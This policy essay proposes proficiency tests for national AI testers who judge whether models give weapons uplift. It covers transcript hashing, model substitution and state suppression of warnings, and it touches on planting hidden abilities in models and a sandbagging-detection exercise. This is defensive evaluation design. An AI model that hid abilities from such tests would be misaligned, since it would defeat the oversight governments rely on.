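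AI testers could avoid this problem more easily than a chemical laboratory can, because copying logs takes little effort. A tester that can't share sensitive transcripts could send other governments a hash of each file on the day it creates it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. If the tester later let B's experts read the transcripts in a secure room, the experts could recalculate the hashes and confirm that nobody had altered the files since.

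Hashes can't show that the transcripts came from the right model. A developer or tester could substitute a weaker model before the evaluation, as staff in Sochi allegedly substituted clean urine, and every later record would still be accurate. An inspector could detect this only if the developer also provided a hash of the model's files to compare with the version in public use. A tester that reaches the model only over the internet can't make this comparison itself.

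### When a state tests its own developer

The risk of dishonesty is probably greatest when a state tests a model from its own country. The Moscow laboratory had a similar conflict of interest, because the ministry that oversaw it also wanted Russian athletes to win. In January 2014, Rodchenkov told WADA's science director that he worked in a system that forced him to do things. A national AI tester could face similar pressure even if its staff are honest.

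The pressure could have several sources. A government may want a successful national developer to sell its models abroad. It may also want to keep a dangerous ability secret so that its own armed forces can study it. A tester whose access depends on a voluntary agreement may worry about losing that access if it reports an unwelcome finding.

Most of these pressures push towards a reassuring finding, so State B should give more weight to a warning from A's tester about A's own model than to a reassurance. The strong tester in the earlier comparison of missed dangers and false alarms judged 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. Suppose A's government suppresses a fifth of that tester's warnings at random and reports those models as safe.

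| | No suppression | One-fifth of warnings suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model reported as dangerous is dangerous | 68% (95 of 140) | 68% (76 of 112) |
| Chance that a model reported as safe is dangerous | 0.6% (5 of 860) | 2.7% (24 of 888) |

The suppression makes a reassuring report more than four times as likely to be wrong, but the remaining warnings are as reliable as before. With a rival's model, the incentives may be reversed, so B should be more sceptical of a warning.

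Keeping State A's tester out of cases that involve its own developers would waste the tester with the best access and perhaps the most relevant expertise. The work could instead be divided as it was after the Salisbury poisoning. Porton Down, the British government's own laboratory, identified the nerve agent first. The OPCW then collected its own samples and had other laboratories analyse them, without British involvement. In an AI case, A's tester could evaluate the model first and share its methods, but B would rely on a reassuring finding only after a qualified tester from another state had confirmed it. B could act on a warning straight away, at least by delaying its own use of the model.

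## Who could run such a scheme, and what would a pass entitle a tester to?

State B can ask a qualified tester in another country for a second finding only if somebody decides which testers qualify. Nobody seems to do this for testing AI weapons uplift. People have proposed ways to qualify AI evaluators, but mostly for private auditors.

### Proposals for qualifying AI evaluators

In fathomai's article *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says he would build accreditation before anything else, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues in the same article that people will always suspect an auditor paid by its client, so an accreditor should stand above both the auditor and the client. A government that receives an uplift finding from a foreign laboratory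 has much the same problem as the clients Brown describes, though it may worry more about political pressure than about fees.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier models, with several tiers, endorsements for specialties and an oversight board. Part of the reasoning is that today's evaluators are few, often focus on particular risks and depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. The endorsements are the most useful part for weapons testing, because a tester that is good at cybersecurity may know little about toxins.

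*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would instead build on the existing network of national institutes. The institutes would harmonise their evaluations, which developers should welcome because they would face fewer different tests. The institutes could also specialise, with one concentrating on "biological upskilling", which is close to weapons uplift. But specialising would only divide up the work, and governments would still not know whether the specialist was competent.

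None of these proposals seems to include a proficiency test for weapons uplift, nor does the British suggestion that the UK Accreditation Service should certify private evaluators.

Existing accreditation is a poor substitute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries, counts membership of the old ILAC or International Accreditation Forum arrangements towards a country's capacity for cross-border cooperation on AI. Such membership shows that a country's accreditation body can assess a food laboratory, but not that anyone there could assess an AI weapons tester.

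An accreditation body would also struggle to find a method to check the tester against. NIST plans a high-level standard on AI testing without specific instructions on methods. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guidance from the institutes' network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers existing tests that are graded automatically. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, and a weapons uplift finding may depend on all of these. The AI Security Institute says members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

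A proficiency test partly avoids this problem. The organiser scores a tester's answers and can let the tester choose its own method, so governments can find out who is good at testing models without first agreeing on the best way to do it.

### Possible organisers

The table compares four possible organisers.

| Organiser | Control of test items | Access to models | Cost | Acceptable to China and the US? |
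|---|---|---|---|---|
| New international secretariat, with national testers taking turns to help | Strong, because permanent staff choose the items and the helpers change | Needs new agreements with developers or governments | Highest | Neutral in principle, but the US opposes global control of AI |
| Existing network of institutes | Weaker, because members would write tests for close colleagues | Best, because some members already work with developers | Lowest | The US is a member and China is not |
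| Accredited private provider | Strong, if its staff have no ties to the testers | Weakest, because it depends on developers' goodwill | Moderate | Either might object to the provider's nationality or funding |
| China and the US bilaterally | Each side makes items for the other | Each can use its own country's models | Low | Possible, but other states could take part only if invited |

Access to frontier models matters less in a proficiency test than in a real evaluation. An organiser can plant a harmless ability in a model that anyone can download, so even a private provider could run most of a test without a developer's permission. The provider would need a frontier model only to check whether skill on planted abilities carries over to such models.

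The organiser should, however, give participants the same kind of access they get in their real work. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that wider access makes both missed dangers and false alarms less likely, though it creates security problems. A tester that passes with access to a model's files might do much worse when a developer lets it use only the public website.

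The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules that would give those evaluating a model for the European Commission access to its files, the computers that run it and everything the developer's employees can use. If the EU adopts these rules, its AI Office could soon have a legal right of access that Britain's institute lacks.

Cost is unlikely to prevent a scheme. If participants worked at the pace of the team in the British sandbagging game, a test with ten planted abilities and five blanks would take each of them 720 hours, or about 18 weeks' work for one person. If all ten network members took part, the total would be 7,200 hours, or roughly four years' work for one person. Preparing and running the models would cost extra.

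A private provider would need a steady income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments, because charitable money is unpredictable and too small. The same fund could pay for proficiency testing. But developers would then be funding tests of the laboratories that evaluate their models, so they should have no say over the test items or scores. Charging governments a participation fee would be simpler.

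The most practical start is probably a pilot within the existing network, with an outside contractor making the test items. The institutes already know how to run joint exercises. The contractor would remove the network's main weakness as an organiser, which is that the members best able to build difficult items are also those whose scores other governments most want to see. If Britain and Singapore prepared every round, nobody would test them. A permanent secretariat could take over later if enough governments came to rely on the results.

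### What China and the United States might accept

China's absence from the network is a serious gap, because Chinese developers make some of the most capable downloadable models. The most obvious way to include China is through the dialogue on "super intelligence" that it and the US agreed to in September 2026. Berkowitz reported that the dialogue would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

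The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little that would help a testing scheme, and none of the accounts cited here mentions a joint test. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, and Washington had just tightened its controls on technology exports. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

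On the same day, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A proficiency test puts no obligation on developers, and both countries' laboratories already take the OPCW's tests, so American officials might accept one as a purely technical exercise. They would probably resist promising to act on foreign findings.

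The two countries could begin by exchanging test models. Each would take a model from its own country, plant harmless abilities in some copies, leave others as blanks and send them all to the other. A third party would hold sealed copies of the answers. Neither government would have to trust an organiser, and two participants would be enough because the answers are known.

Each side in the exchange would be running files from a rival, so it would want to use isolated computers. Each would also learn how good the other is at finding hidden abilities, which is useful intelligence. A tester might therefore hold back its best methods, and its score would then show only a lower limit on its ability. Other states would benefit only if both sides published their results.

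The technical staff of the planned US-China AI incident channel could also run a proficiency test. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that these staff could work through existing AI safety institutions. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship can support.

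### A precedent in software security

Governments already accept one another's security tests of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a laboratory tests the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Before other members accept a new body's certificates, their experts observe it certifying real products. The US belongs to the arrangement and China does not.

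The arrangement has narrowed. Members once recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven general levels of assurance. Since 2014, they have mostly recognised only the two lowest levels, along with certificates based on detailed requirements that members wrote together for a type of product. A member may also decline a certificate if the product will protect classified information.

At the higher levels, the laboratory has to look harder for weaknesses that nobody has listed in advance, so the evaluation depends more on its ingenuity. Weapons uplift testing also depends on ingenuity, because a tester has to search for abilities that a model may not readily show. If governments that have cooperated on software for decades limit recognition in this way, they are unlikely to accept foreign uplift findings without conditions.

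Planted flaws also suit tests of software security. An organiser can put a weakness into a sample product, confirm that an attack works and see which laboratories find it. The cybersecurity tasks in the institutes' July 2025 exercise contained such weaknesses, although the exercise used them to test AI agents.

### Why a test of testers can be slower than the models

New fields can take a long time to reach an official test. The OPCW held seven exercises and one trial test on biological toxins between 2016 and 2024. It ran a second trial, on ricin, from August 2025 to March 2026, and still describes that trial as a step towards an official test. This second trial was voluntary and did not count towards designation.

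The results suggest that many laboratories are ready. Of the 26 that took the trial for a grade, 21 found ricin in every sample that contained it, three missed it in one sample, and two found it in fewer than half. Nobody reported a false positive. Participants had agreed on the guidelines and report format beforehand. The OPCW's own laboratory both prepared the samples and marked the reports, though it doesn't do both in its established tests. An AI scheme could copy this arrangement at first, while few outsiders know how to make the test items, and bring in outside helpers in rotation later.

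AI testers needn't take ten years. An organiser can copy a model in minutes and doesn't have to ship toxins through customs. If it held two practice rounds a year, in four years it would have held eight, as many as the OPCW held before its second trial. It could also publish unofficial scores from the start, and governments could treat them as preliminary evidence.

Even an established test is slow compared with the pace of AI development. An OPCW round takes about five months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2026 that the best model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks, so the best model could be replaced about three times during one round.

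This matters less than it seems to, because the test examines the tester rather than the latest model. The OPCW does not test laboratories on every chemical they might meet. It relies on skills that apply across chemicals, such as cleaning up a sample and documenting a result, and these change slowly. A tester's habits of trying many prompts, checking its graders and keeping full logs should likewise remain useful when a new model arrives.

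Some changes would make a pass less reliable as evidence of a tester's competence. A tester's score on chat models is weak evidence that it can test agents that work for hours with tools. The tester may also replace the software it used to pass, or lose staff. If each member of a four-person team has an independent 25% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that the whole team is still there a year after the test is only about 32% (0.75<sup>4</sup>).

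A yearly test seems a reasonable compromise, with an earlier one after a major change in staff, software or the kind of model that developers release. But if a new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, a tester whose work deteriorates halfway between yearly tests could examine three or four leading models before anyone finds out. The organiser could reduce this risk by sending testers a small batch of transcripts to grade every few months.

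### What a pass would mean

A pass should allow others to rely on a tester for certain work, for a limited time. An invented entry in a public register shows what this could look like.

| | State A's tester |
|---|---|
| Weapon type | Chemical |
| Methods | Question sets and agent tasks |
| Not covered | Human trials and biological weapons |
| Access | A version of the model without safeguards |
| Valid | For 12 months, unless staff or software change substantially |
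| Score | Found nine of ten planted abilities, with one false alarm on five blanks |

Weapon types and methods need separate entries because they take different skills. Human trials are too slow and uncertain to score in a proficiency test, so specialists from other countries could review the plan and observe the work instead.

Eligibility would leave state B free to decide whether to accept A's finding. If acceptance were automatic, B would also have to accept A's choice of threat and threshold, even if B's own threshold was stricter. With eligibility alone, B could trust A's scores but draw its own conclusion from them. It could also refuse to rely on a reassuring finding about one of A's own models.

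The conditions of each evaluation matter as well as the tester's skill. Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It requires that testers have enough time, enough access to the model (at a minimum, freedom to ask it open-ended questions) and enough computing power to explore and refine their tests. They must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. An evaluation would fail these conditions if a qualified tester got two days with the model and had to let the developer edit its report. B should therefore ask for both a current qualification and a statement that the evaluation met AEF-1 or a similar standard.

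A tester that fails should lose its eligibility quickly but be able to regain it. Even the strong tester described earlier would fail about 9% of tests with ten planted abilities and one miss allowed. If the organiser offers a prompt retest with new items, the strong tester will fail both only about 0.7% of the time, while the weak tester's chance of passing will rise from about 5% to 9%. A retest would therefore protect good testers while reducing safety only modestly. The organiser should allow only one, since almost any tester would eventually pass with unlimited attempts.

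A suspension should also lead other governments to review the tester's recent work. If a tester passed in January and failed the following January, nobody would know when its work got worse, so any reassuring finding it made between the two tests would be in doubt. Warnings would be less affected, because experts could check them against the transcripts. A state might even require qualification only for findings that a model is safe.

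### States without computing resources

Most countries have no institute that can run a large model, so they would have to choose between other countries' findings. Publishing testers' scores would help them choose by showing which foreign testers miss dangers.

Countries that want to take part themselves need specialist staff and authority over the work, as well as any computing time they borrow. In one medical imaging study that Adan and colleagues examined, hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, while others designed and ran the evaluation. The evaluation needed only a single consumer-grade chip, but the hospitals lacked specialist staff and authority over the work. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but the public record shows no dedicated computing power.

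Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint exercises get direct access to models and computing power, on written terms that last several years. They also recommend that participants be free to publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build. These terms would suit a proficiency scheme, except that the organiser would have to keep its test items secret until it retired them.

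Training would help too. The OPCW's *Call for Applications for an Online Proficiency Testing Course* (2026) offered up to 40 chemists from member states two weeks of instruction, which included how to approach a proficiency test and write the report. The OPCW also runs a twinning and assistance programme for laboratories. An AI scheme could pair a new institute with an experienced one for a practice round, as long as the two worked separately when the scores counted.

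A country could also qualify only as a grader. Grading transcripts takes trained people and a secure room but almost no computing power, and Kenya and Canada have already done it in the joint exercises. A qualified grader could re-mark a sample of another tester's transcripts before the grader's own government relied on that tester's finding.
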